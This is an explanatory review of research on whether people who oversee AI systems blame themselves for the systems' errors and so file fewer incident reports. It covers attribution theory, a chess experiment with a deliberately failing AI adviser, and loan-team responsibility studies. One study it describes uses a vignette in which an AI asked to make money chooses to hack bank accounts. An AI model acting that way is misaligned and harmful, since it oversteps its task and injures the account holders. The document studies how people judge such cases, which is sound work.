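# When overseers blame themselves for AI errors and stop reporting them

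## How people explain failures and why oversight depends on their reports

Companies, hospitals and public bodies employ overseers, people whose job includes checking what an AI system has produced or done and stepping in or reporting when it is wrong. Catching one error protects one customer or patient, but it does not correct the system. The engineers who could correct it usually work somewhere else and depend on incident reports, which people file with an employer, a manufacturer or an authority after a failure or a near miss (a failure that could have caused harm but did not). Under-reporting is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that people report. Lack of time or fear of punishment can cause it. A less obvious possible cause is that overseers conclude the failure was their own and so see nothing to report.

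In an invented example, a clerk at an insurance company approves payments that an AI system calculates from scanned invoices. The system reads £125.00 as £12,500, the clerk approves the payment, and the customer later rings to ask about the extra money. The clerk now needs an explanation, which psychologists call an attribution. It could be "I was going too fast" or "The system drops decimal points."

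The system misread the invoice and the clerk missed the misreading, so one payment contains two failures, and the clerk may well remember only one of them. If the clerk sees a fault in the system, they have to write to someone who can fix it. If they see only their own slip, they can decide to slow down and tell no one, even though the same software may be dropping decimal points at forty other desks.

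The claim that self-blame silences overseers assumes that AI errors lead overseers to blame themselves, and that this self-blame makes them less likely to report the errors. Self-blame here means attributing a failure to oneself, whether or not one caused it. Each assumption needs its own evidence. For example, a study showing that nurses who feel guilty report fewer errors would support the second assumption, but it would not show that an AI error makes nurses feel guilty. The psychology of attribution, most of it much older than the AI systems in question, offers reasons to believe both assumptions and reasons to doubt them.

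### Three properties of a cause

People can explain a failure in endless ways, but Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, classified all perceived causes by three properties. These are locus (whether the cause is inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it at will). Controllability was added last, after the psychologist Rosenbaum pointed out in 1972 that mood and effort are both internal and temporary, yet a person can decide to try harder but cannot simply decide to be in a better mood. When researchers later asked ordinary people to rate or sort causes and analysed the answers statistically, they found roughly the same three properties, though not in every study. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner described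 the findings on these properties of his own theory as "definitively replicable".

The clerk's possible explanations fall into different places on this scheme:

| The clerk's explanation | Locus | Stability | Could the clerk have controlled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I rushed that one" | Internal | Passing | Yes |
| "I have no eye for figures" | Internal | Lasting | No |
| "The software drops decimal points" | External | Lasting | No |
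| "That scan was smudged" | External | Passing | No |

These classifications only describe how people typically see each cause. Weiner stressed that the same cause can mean different things to different people. For example, one person treats luck as chance, while another treats it as a personal quality.

People who attribute a failure to a stable, or lasting, cause expect it to happen again, while those who attribute it to a passing cause may not. In one study that Weiner cites, consumers who blamed a faulty product on a bad company wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment preferred an exchange. For this reason, a clerk may stay silent about an error even without being embarrassed by it. A clerk who "rushed that one" expects no repeat, provided they slow down, and so sees nothing to warn anyone about. A clerk who blames a smudged scan may also stay quiet because they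 don't expect another. Overseers who blame something other than themselves may therefore still not report an error, though they are more likely to if they think the fault will recur.

Controllability also affects whether people feel guilt or shame after a failure. In the studies Weiner reviewed, people tended to feel guilt when they failed through lack of effort, and shame or humiliation when they failed through lack of ability. Guilt moves people to act and make amends, while shame makes them withdraw. Weiner gives the example of a boy who plays badly in a baseball game and stays home for the next one, and notes that another boy might have taken extra batting practice instead.

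In this theory, self-blame can make an overseer either more or less likely to report an error. A guilty overseer might report more readily than one who feels nothing, as a way of making amends. But extra batting practice is also a way of making amends, and a clerk might similarly respond by reading each invoice twice, which does nothing for the other forty desks. Weiner also warned that the pairing of causes with emotions is common but not invariable, and that people sometimes feel guilty about outcomes they are not responsible for.

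### Blaming what one did, or what one is

The psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman drew a similar distinction between two kinds of self-blame. She wanted to explain why a 1977 study had found that accident victims who blamed themselves coped better in the following months, a result that conflicts with the idea that self-blame is simply harmful. Behavioural self-blame is directed at something a person did and could do differently next time ("I should have opened the invoice"). Characterological self-blame is directed at a lasting trait; Glinder and Compas (1999) give the example "I blame myself for being the person I am". They explain that Janoff-Bulman expected the characterological kind to go with poor adjustment because it involves feeling helpless to change the trait.

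Combining the two theories gives a reasonable but not firmly supported hypothesis that overseers who blame their behaviour will feel guilt and act on it by reporting the error, while those who blame their character will feel shame, withdraw and hide it. Findings on Janoff-Bulman's predictions have been inconsistent. The thesis *Perceived modifiability of self-blame attributions for negative life events* proposes that this is because people often think they can change their character as well as their behaviour. Its 62 participants, who described a recent bad event in their lives, did see both kinds of cause as changeable. The sample is small and the events had nothing to do with machines. Still, if an overseer who thinks "I'm careless" also thinks they can become more careful, the two kinds of self-blame may lead to much the same conduct.

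A questionnaire that records only whether overseers blame themselves groups together people who, according to both theories, are likely to behave differently.

### The usual tendency runs the other way

A large body of evidence counts against the idea that AI errors lead overseers to blame themselves. People generally credit themselves for successes and blame other causes for failures, which is called self-serving bias. In *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.96. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. People's explanations of good and bad events therefore differed by nearly one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The bias appeared in almost every sample, but its size varied. It was 1.05 in samples from the United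 States, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression.

The self-serving bias also appears when the results are real and people care about them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context* (2019) covers 69 studies of organised sport and reports an effect of 0.62 for personal outcomes. The bias can persist when people work with an AI system. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) found a self-serving tendency among students who had consulted ChatGPT.

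This evidence suggests that the clerk will blame the software, which is external and cannot dispute the blame, but it does not rule out self-blame. The effect size measures the difference between how people explain successes and how they explain failures. Even where that difference is large, people could still blame themselves for a substantial share of failures. The effect is also an average, so it could be reversed in some situations.

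Mental load seems to make people more likely to blame themselves for a failure. *Automatic Ability Attribution after Failure* reports experiments in which people whose attention was taxed blamed a failure on their own ability more than people with attention to spare. They did so even when ability was not a plausible cause and they knew of other possible ones. The proposed explanation is that people blame their ability automatically and need spare attention to correct the thought. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who review a long queue of AI outputs under time pressure may be especially prone to blaming themselves, because they have little attention left to consider whether the AI was at fault.

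Simple everyday tools are another exception. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (2013) observes that people who cannot work an object tend to blame themselves, which reverses the usual pattern of blaming circumstances. They do this most when the task looks easy and when they believe, usually wrongly, that everyone else can manage it. Approving or rejecting an AI output can look very easy, and an overseer working alone through a private queue has little chance to find out that colleagues are missing the same errors.

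### A general belief differs from a judgement about one failure

Research on reporting sometimes measures locus of control, a trait that is easily confused with how a person explains a particular failure. The psychologist Julian Rotter introduced the concept, which describes how far a person generally believes that outcomes depend on their own actions (internal control) or on outside forces (external control). The textbook chapter *Rotter and Mischel* quotes a definition by Rotter and Hochreich that lists the outside forces as "luck, fate, chance, or powerful others". Rotter's questionnaire has 29 items, each requiring a choice between two statements, according to UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)*. In one item, the respondent chooses between the view that bad luck plays a part in many of the unhappy things in people's lives and a different explanation of misfortune. The item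 is about people's lives in general, not a particular event.

An attribution concerns one event. The clerk might score as strongly internal and still blame the software for the £12,500 because a colleague has just shown them three identical misreadings, while someone with strongly external beliefs might remember looking out of the window and blame themselves. A score on Rotter's scale may make some attributions more likely, but it cannot replace asking people why this failure happened.

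The scale also combines two of Weiner's properties. Weiner gave the example of a pupil who fails mathematics and blames poor aptitude. The cause is internal, so in Rotter's terms the pupil perceives internal control, yet the pupil feels no control over aptitude. Weiner therefore preferred the term "locus of causality" for his own property. The distinction matters for reporting because people who believe their actions make a difference may file more reports, thinking that reports change things, whomever they blame for the incident. Studies that compare pilots' locus of control with their use of reporting systems are evidence about that general belief, and only indirectly about self-blame.

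### How a shared problem stays hidden

Norman argues that when a faulty device gives many people the same trouble, each of them thinks they are the only one having it, and nobody wants to admit to it. Norman calls the result a "conspiracy of silence", although people reach the same mistaken conclusion separately, without conspiring. The silence sustains itself because users who never hear others mention the difficulty go on believing that no one else has it, and the designer, who hears no complaints, assumes the design is sound.

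Norman saw this happen at a large computer company that had asked him to evaluate a new product. Its keyboard had a Return key and an Enter key with similar functions and positions, and pressing the wrong one permanently erased the last few minutes of work. Norman kept making the mistake and told the designer that others surely did too. The designer asked whether he had read the manual and said nobody else had ever complained, even though the company's own employees had used the system for months. When the two of them asked some of the employees, they said they often pressed the wrong key. The company had encouraged them to report every problem, and they did so whenever the system stopped working or behaved strangely. They had not reported the key error because they blamed themselves for it.

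This is one story, told from memory and without any counts, but it is worth more than most anecdotes because it weakens the usual rival explanations. The employees had a way to report problems, were encouraged to use it, and did use it for other problems, so neither laziness nor a missing form explains the missing reports. The story is also some evidence against the hope that behavioural self-blame leads to guilt, and guilt to reporting. These employees blamed an act, a wrong keystroke that they could avoid next time, and still stayed silent.

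Norman's example applies to AI oversight only with some care. His employees pressed the wrong key themselves, whereas the clerk's software misread the invoice on its own. An obviously bizarre AI output resembles the strange behaviour that those employees did report. The closest parallel to the wrong key press is a plausible output that the overseer approved, because the overseer can then blame themselves for approving it. If self-blame does suppress reports of AI errors, it probably does so most for errors that overseers approved.

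Expertise may make matters worse. In a 2006 interview with the patient-safety website PSNet, *In Conversation With...Donald A. Norman, PhD*, Norman described a belief he found across all professions that skilled people do not make mistakes, so anyone who makes one must not have been good enough. Professionals apply this belief to themselves as well as to colleagues. They then cover up, deny or punish the mistake instead of asking what caused it. Overseers often hold their posts because of their skill, so reporting an error they approved also means reporting a lapse in that skill.

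### What a change in self-blame does to the number of reports

A hypothetical example shows how much self-blame could reduce reporting. Suppose overseers notice 1,000 AI errors in a year, and report 50% of the errors they blame on the AI but only 10% of those they blame on themselves. If they blame themselves for 40% of the errors, they file 340 reports, 300 about errors they blame on the AI and 40 about errors they blame on themselves. If self-blame rises to 70%, perhaps because a new manager keeps reminding everyone that they are responsible for what they approve, reports fall to 220 even though the AI makes as many errors as before. A manager who judged the system by its incident count would think it had improved by about a third.

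If people who blame themselves instead feel obliged to own up and report 60% of those errors, and the other assumptions stay the same, the same rise in self-blame increases the total from 540 to 570.

| Errors blamed on self | Share of those reported | Reports blaming the AI | Reports blaming oneself | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| 70% | 10% | 150 | 70 | 220 |
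| 40% | 60% | 300 | 240 | 540 |
| 70% | 60% | 150 | 420 | 570 |

Suppose overseers notice N errors and blame themselves for a share s of them. If they report a share a of the errors they blame on the AI and a share b of those they blame on themselves, they make N[(1 − s)a + sb] reports. As s rises, this total falls if b is smaller than a, grows if b is larger, and stays the same if they are equal. To determine whether self-blame increases or reduces reporting, researchers therefore need to compare a and b as well as show that overseers blame themselves for AI errors.

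The total can also mislead. A clerk who accepts blame may write "approved the wrong amount, will take more care", and the employer may file that under human error. Norman writes that organisations tend to respond to this label by punishing or dismissing the person, or perhaps revising the training, while the underlying cause remains and can lead someone else into the same error. In the invented figures, the reports that blame the AI drop from 300 to 150 whichever way self-blamers behave. If all the self-blaming reports are filed under human error, engineers who search the records for AI faults will find half as many reports as before, even in the version where the total has risen.

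## A chess experiment in which people doubted themselves instead of a failing AI

A chess experiment provides some early evidence that people blame themselves for an AI's mistakes. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave players an AI adviser that was sometimes very bad. They concluded that people often blame themselves when they should blame the AI, and so enter a "vicious cycle" of relying on an AI that performs poorly. The players had nobody to report the AI to, so the experiment didn't test whether self-blame stops people from reporting errors.

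### The puzzles and the rigged adviser

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment with 100 participants who all knew the rules of chess. Each solved three practice puzzles and then 30 real ones. In each puzzle, the player chose a move alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. The player was then told whether the final move was advantageous or disadvantageous. Players gained five points for an advantageous move and lost five for a disadvantageous one, and those who finished with more than 40 points won a cash prize.

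The suggestions came from Stockfish, a chess engine, and the researchers controlled how often they were bad. Good suggestions were the engine's top-ranked move, and bad ones were its seventh-ranked move, which the researchers made sure was always disadvantageous. For half of the players, the AI was right 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. The other half had the reverse order, with 20% accuracy in the first 20 puzzles and 80% in the last ten.

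Under these rules, a player who always followed the AI would gain about three points per puzzle while it was good and lose about three while it was bad. They would finish at around +30 in one group and −30 in the other, and neither score was enough for the prize. To win, players had to overrule the AI at least some of the time, as an overseer must.

After each puzzle, the players answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and then the same question about the AI. They chose from five answers, ranging from "Very bad" to "Very good", which the researchers scored from 0 to 1.

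Poor AI performance lowered players' confidence in themselves, according to the Carnegie Mellon University group's project page, *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*. Their self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, then drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. This is odd, because a player who had just watched the AI fail several times could have rated it "Very bad" and ignored it.

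### Which parts of the cycle the researchers measured

| Step in the cycle | Evidence in the chess experiment |
|---|---|
| The player accepts a bad suggestion and loses points | Recorded for every puzzle |
| The player blames themselves | Inferred, since nobody asked players why a move had failed |
| The player's self-confidence falls | Measured by a rating after every puzzle |
| The player accepts more of the AI's suggestions | Moves recorded before and after each suggestion, but the connection with self-confidence is a statistical association |
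| The player loses more points | Follows from the scoring for as long as the AI stays bad |

The step that matters most for self-blame therefore has the least direct evidence. Chong and colleagues fitted their data to a mathematical model of how different experiences change a person's confidence. A player who accepts a bad suggestion, loses five points and then rates their own chess lower appears to have taken the blame for the AI's mistake, but the lower rating could have other causes.

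One possible explanation is that bad results discourage people no matter who is at fault. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, summarise the chess result without referring to blame. They say that a worse AI produced more errors in the joint decisions, and negative feedback on those errors lowered self-confidence. A player who always followed the bad AI would see about 16 disadvantageous moves in 20 puzzles, and might well feel less confident at chess without having formed any view about the cause.

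The players may also have been partly right to doubt themselves. Failing to see that a suggested move is bad is a failure of chess skill. Like the insurance clerk who approved the misread invoice, a player who accepted a bad move added a mistake to the AI's. Calling the drop in confidence a misattribution assumes that the player's share of the blame was small, and the ratings alone can't establish that.

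The feedback made it hard for players to judge their share of the blame correctly. Suppose a player found a good move, dropped it for the AI's bad one and lost five points. The screen showed only whether the final move was good, so the player never learned that their first idea had been good. The dataset also records whether the first move was good, but the researchers hid this from the players. For a sharper test, someone could pick out the puzzles on which players dropped a good move for the AI's bad one, and check whether self-confidence fell there too.

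Players were asked how good they were at chess, which sounds like a question about lasting ability. A lower answer is therefore closer to "I have no eye for figures" than to "I rushed that one". In Weiner's theory, blaming one's ability goes with shame and withdrawal. But players who change their answer from one puzzle to the next may not be thinking of a fixed trait.

The experiment did not assign players to feel confident or doubtful, so the association between self-confidence and accepting suggestions may not be causal. Weaker players might both rate themselves lower and accept more suggestions.

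A related experiment, described by Carnegie Mellon University, gives another reason for caution. People designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that support roofs and bridges, with suggestions from an AI. At first, their self-confidence did not depend on the AI's accuracy. When that accuracy changed partway through, their self-confidence fell whether the AI had become worse or better. Self-blame for the AI's errors can't explain why people lost confidence when it improved. Perhaps people find any unannounced change in a partner unsettling.

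The comparison also needs a baseline. In an older experiment, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who received feedback had an average confidence in their decisions of 4.0 with a good automated aid, 3.3 with a worse one, and 3.48 with no aid. The good aid raised confidence, while the worse one left it roughly unchanged, since 3.3 did not differ significantly from 3.48. Chong and colleagues recorded players' self-confidence before any contact with the AI, so their data can be used to check whether it fell below its starting level or only lost an earlier gain.

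### Self-confidence also follows the AI's stated confidence

The chess AI suggested moves without showing how sure it was. Li and colleagues tested what happens when an AI states its confidence. Their 270 participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average stated confidence was also about 80%.

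During the round with the AI, the gap between people's confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. In the last round, without the AI, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Confidence fell among some people who had begun more confident than the AI and rose among some who had begun less confident. People's accuracy when working alone averaged 64% and did not change significantly between rounds, so many of those whose confidence rose towards the AI's 80% had not become more accurate.

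Participants' self-confidence also became a worse indicator of their accuracy. In the first round, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but in the next two rounds the correlation was close to zero. An overseer whose confidence doesn't track their accuracy can't use it to decide when to overrule the AI.

A third of the participants had a role resembling oversight, in which they recorded their own guess and then watched the AI make the decision. They had no power to step in, but their confidence still shifted, and Li and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the people who used the AI as an adviser or a partner.

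These results complicate the chess findings, because a failing AI that sounds confident could make its overseer more confident too. Which effect is stronger probably depends on feedback. When Li and colleagues told people after each guess whether it was right, their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and the effect was no longer significant once the AI was gone. Without that feedback, the effect persisted. The chess players got a verdict on every move within seconds, while the insurance clerk learns of a wrong payment only if a customer rings. Many overseers may never get the frequent negative feedback that starts the chess players' cycle of self-doubt.

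This is an extrapolation, because the AI in the income experiment performed well throughout. Li and colleagues note that people might disregard the stated confidence of an AI they think performs poorly.

### AI advice can make people feel more capable

Research on generative AI supports one part of the cycle and goes against another. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and offered them advice written by GPT-4. People who were less confident in their own planning were more likely to ask for the advice and followed it more closely. This fits the chess finding that people with less confidence in themselves relied more on the AI.

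In a second study with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received the AI's advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, which would stop the cycle if it happened generally. But nobody told these participants that anything was wrong with the advice, whereas the chess players were told about every bad move.

The advice was in fact flawed, because Colombatto and colleagues had removed an important step from each piece. In the first study, only 15% of the plans written with advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of those written without it. The plans written with advice otherwise covered more of the steps in a model answer, 55% compared with 27%. People had chosen whether to ask for advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on a human reader to notice what an AI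 has left out.

Self-confidence had no detectable effect on whether people included the step the AI left out, but so few included it that a modest effect would be hard to see. People who doubt themselves may consult an AI more often, but confident people can also miss its omissions when they consult it.

Ren came closest to asking the question that the chess players were not asked. Students in that study answered a problem, consulted ChatGPT, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated how far the outcome was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Their ratings were self-serving, as the previous section noted. The students had accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong answers while their average confidence rose from 67 to 76 out of 100, so people can evidently follow a lot of bad advice without doubting themselves first.

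Ren's result is better evidence about blame than the chess study, because Ren asked about causes directly and Chong and colleagues did not. It is evidence against self-blame, but it does not refute the chess study. The self-serving bias Ren found was modest (0.42 on an index built from seven-point ratings) and, like other measures of such bias, is compatible with a good deal of self-blame. ChatGPT was also right about two thirds of the time, far more often than the chess AI in its bad phase.

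Ren also tested a remedy in which some students had to answer three short questions before finalising their answer, including what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. These students accepted only 39.7% of its wrong answers. They also attributed their errors less to the AI's advice, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Overseers trained this way might catch more errors but be less inclined to blame the AI for the ones they miss.

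*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues more broadly that AI help raises people's estimates of their own competence, and cites the experiment by Li and colleagues as part of the evidence. The experiment supports this only for people who started out less confident than the AI, since some of the others lost confidence.

### When the failure arrives late

In all of these experiments, each answer was independent of the others. Errors are harder to trace when several decisions and several AI systems contribute to one result. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. The player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Each minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The analysis covers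 26 players, who each played six games.

The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the defence that had made them lose and delayed their attack instead, which had comparatively little effect on the score.

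Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong AI agent. The players' moves can't confirm that, because the attack adviser had recommended attacking early, so a player who delays the next attack might be blaming either that adviser or themselves for attacking too soon. After each game, the researchers asked whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games rather than from a proof, so their standard for a wrong correction is approximate.

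The game raises a reporting problem separate from self-blame. An overseer who is willing to report may name the wrong system, and engineers then spend time on software that works while the faulty system keeps running.

### Self-doubt can hide an error before anyone could report it

None of these participants was a professional overseer. The chess players worked out their own answer before they saw the AI's, but an overseer with a long queue may not have time to do that. Their mistakes harmed nobody else. Their AI was wrong four times out of five in its bad phase, and an employer would probably switch off such a system within days. A professional might be harder to discourage than a casual chess player, or might have more pride at stake.

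The habit of deferring to the AI could plausibly carry over. A report starts when an overseer thinks an output is wrong. Suppose the insurance clerk sees £12,500, finds it rather high, but decides that the software must know better and approves it. The clerk now believes that no error has occurred, so there is nothing to report and, so far, nothing to feel guilty about.

People readily give way like this. In the income experiment, when participants used the AI as an adviser and their first guess differed from its answer, they ended up agreeing with it at least 60% of the time. This was reasonable because the AI was more accurate than they were. But deferring is harmful in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong, which are the ones employers pay overseers to catch.

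In the previous section's invented example, overseers noticed 1,000 errors and reported 340. If self-doubt led them to accept 400 of those errors as correct, they would notice only 600 and, reporting the same 34%, would file 204 reports. A survey that asked overseers how often they report the errors they notice would show no change, because they would be no more reluctant to report.

Self-doubt could instead make an overseer read more slowly or ask for help. The chess players could turn only to the AI when they were unsure, but a clerk may be able to ask a colleague whether £12,500 looks right.

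## Loan-decision experiments on blame shared between a person and an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about responsibility, whereas Chong and colleagues had inferred blame from chess players' falling self-confidence. The 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, then divided the responsibility between the two members. In all four studies, participants gave the person a larger share when the other member was an AI system than when it was a human colleague. These results are evidence on whether AI errors lead people to blame themselves, but they can't show whether self-blame keeps people from reporting errors, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they would report anything.

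### The imagined bank team

In Study 1, 302 people imagined working in a bank's credit and loan department. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI system or a colleague as a partner. The pair checked loan applications against identity documents and payslips and decided how much to lend. Participants then read that customers had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit had found the team responsible. Participants did not learn which of the two had made the mistake.

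Participants answered by moving a slider between "You" and either the AI system or the colleague. A score of 0 means the partner was entirely responsible, and 100 means the participant was. The average was 47.81 with an AI partner and 40.81 with a human one.

The later studies kept the bank setting but varied the mistake and whether participants judged their own responsibility or another employee's.

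| Study | Participants | The team's mistake | Person judged | Person's share with an AI partner | Person's share with a human partner | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2, high harm | 602 in both halves | Falsifying a client's finances | "Employee 1" | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2, low harm | | Wrong file numbers | "Employee 1" | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
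| 3 | 296 | Lending more than a client could repay | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4, self | 601 in both halves | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |
| 4, other | | Discriminatory lending | "Jo" | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |

Nyilasy and colleagues give the high-harm figure in Study 2 as 64.59 in one place and 65.59 in another. Only 64.59 fits their other results. With that figure, the gaps in the two halves of the study are 13.17 and 11.13 points, which average to the 12.15 points they report overall.

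The seriousness of the mistake made no detectable difference to how much responsibility participants shifted towards an AI's human partner. The shift was about as large for wrong file numbers, which made another team work some overtime, as for falsified finances.

The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which left more room to choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gave the clearest result. This matters most for Study 1, where chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a hundred (p = 0.036). Chance was much less likely to produce the gaps in the other studies, and all of them ran in the same direction. However, one research group ran all four studies, and every story was about bank loans.

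### A share near the middle of the scale

In Study 1, participants with an AI partner put their own share of the responsibility at 47.81 on average, slightly below the midpoint. With about 150 people in the group, that is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The gap between the groups appeared because participants with a human partner took clearly less than half. Study 1 therefore shows that people were less ready to blame an AI than a colleague, which is a weaker finding than that they blamed themselves for the AI's mistake. In Studies 3 and 4, participants with an AI partner took slightly more than half of the responsibility.

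Participants also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 33.18 with an AI partner and 23.56 with a human one. Answers spread evenly along the whole slider would have given about 29. The answers about the AI must therefore have gathered towards the two ends, with some people taking nearly all the responsibility and others almost none. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier research with a similar pattern, in which people tended to hold a single party responsible for a bad outcome, either the human or the AI. If overseers divide in this way, two people who see the same system fail could draw opposite conclusions about whose fault it was.

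The wording of the questions may have added to the human's share of the blame. Study 1 used a single question about who was more responsible, while the later studies averaged the answers to three questions, including one about who should take most of the punishment. A bank can discipline an employee but not a piece of software, so a participant who thought the AI had caused the mistake might still have assigned the punishment to the person. Studies 1 and 4 can be roughly compared because they used the same story about discrimination. The gap between AI and human partners was 7.00 points with the single question and 10.34 with all three. The difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance, since the two studies had different participants. The data are public, so other researchers could drop the punishment question and see how much of the effect remains.

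### Why an AI partner may leave the person with more responsibility

Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by arguing that AI systems seem less autonomous than people. We usually blame someone less if they had little choice about what they did, as when an employee follows strict orders. An AI system works within limits that other people have set, so its human partner looks like the one who could have questioned a decision or refused to approve it.

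In Study 2, participants rated which member of the team had more autonomy, such as the freedom to make decisions without consulting anyone. On a scale where 50 meant equal autonomy, the person scored about 70 when paired with an AI and about 53 when paired with another person. Replacing the human partner with an AI raised the person's autonomy rating by 17.62 points, and each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 points more responsibility. The product, about 5.3 points, is 44% of the 12.15-point total effect on responsibility, so something else must account for the remaining 6.8 points.

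Even the 44% is uncertain, because participants rated responsibility before autonomy. Someone who had just held Employee 1 responsible might have justified that answer by describing Employee 1 as free to act. The researchers also measured autonomy only in Study 2, where participants judged a stranger, so it is an extrapolation to say that the same reasoning leads people to take responsibility themselves.

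Study 4 tested the alternative explanation that people blame the AI less because it seems to lack a mind. Participants rated the AI lower than a colleague on abilities such as telling right from wrong and understanding feelings. But those ratings did not predict how much responsibility participants gave the human, so the AI's perceived lack of a mind does not appear to explain the effect.

### Judging oneself and judging someone else

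In 1998, by contrast, Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass reported that people who worked with a computer tended to credit themselves for good results and blame the computer for bad ones. Serenko and Cocosila later found, in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, that people who used or might use Microsoft's interface agents, a type of software helper, did not always do this. *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007) reported the same result from an experiment with 202 Microsoft Office users.

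*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) gives stronger evidence of self-serving bias. It reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had put a self-driving Tesla in its "Assertive" mode, and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. They rated the person's conduct from −50 to 50, where lower scores meant more blame and worse feelings about what had happened. They gave themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also thought the car was more capable of acting for itself when it was their own.

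This seems to contradict the loan studies, but the comparisons are different. Dong and Bocian compared oneself with another person when both had used an AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compared an AI partner with a human one. Study 4 made both comparisons and found both effects. Participants with an AI partner gave themselves 55.64 points and Jo 64.10, as Dong and Bocian would predict, but they still gave themselves about ten points more than participants with a human partner did.

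Nyilasy and colleagues write that their effect "trumps" the self-serving bias, but their figures don't support this, because participants favoured themselves over Jo by about as much with an AI partner (8.5 points) as with a human one (9.8). The bias remained, and the AI partner added responsibility on top of it.

Dong and Bocian also found a case in which people judged themselves more harshly than others. Participants imagined that they or someone else had $10 to share with a stranger and kept $8 after consulting Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice. Small changes to a question, such as capitalising the first word, could change Delphi's verdict, so the researchers had real examples of it rating the split ethical and unethical. Participants judged themselves more leniently than the other person when Delphi had rated the split ethical (−11.6 against −20.8), but more harshly when it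 had rated the split unethical (−18.2 against −12.9).

An overseer who approves a wrong output has also followed bad advice, so this result suggests that they could use the AI's error as an excuse. That conflicts with the expectation, based on Norman's keyboard story, that people are most likely to blame themselves for errors they approved. But the experiment is not very similar to oversight. Someone who deliberately keeps $8 can say that the adviser agreed, whereas an overseer who misses an error didn't choose to let it through, and their job was to catch bad advice.

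### How much the AI decided by itself

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) contains the clearest examples of people blaming the AI. In its first study, 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. The story made clear that the user's request was harmless and that the AI chose to commit the crime. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45.

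In their second study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The blame reversed when the user chose the harmful act. This supports the autonomy explanation more firmly than Nyilasy and colleagues' ratings do, because Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's autonomy and measured the effect on blame. The effect may be limited, though, because once the AI had chosen the hacking, letting it also choose the aim made almost no difference.

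In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the two had done the same thing. This fits the loan studies, in which both partners had the same task and the person received more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI.

Older findings on autonomy mostly agree. In the 2007 experiment, Office users blamed software helpers more for failures when the helpers were more autonomous. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when it seemed autonomous, and only about as much as the surroundings when it did not. But it also cites an exception, a study in which people held partners with less apparent agency more responsible.

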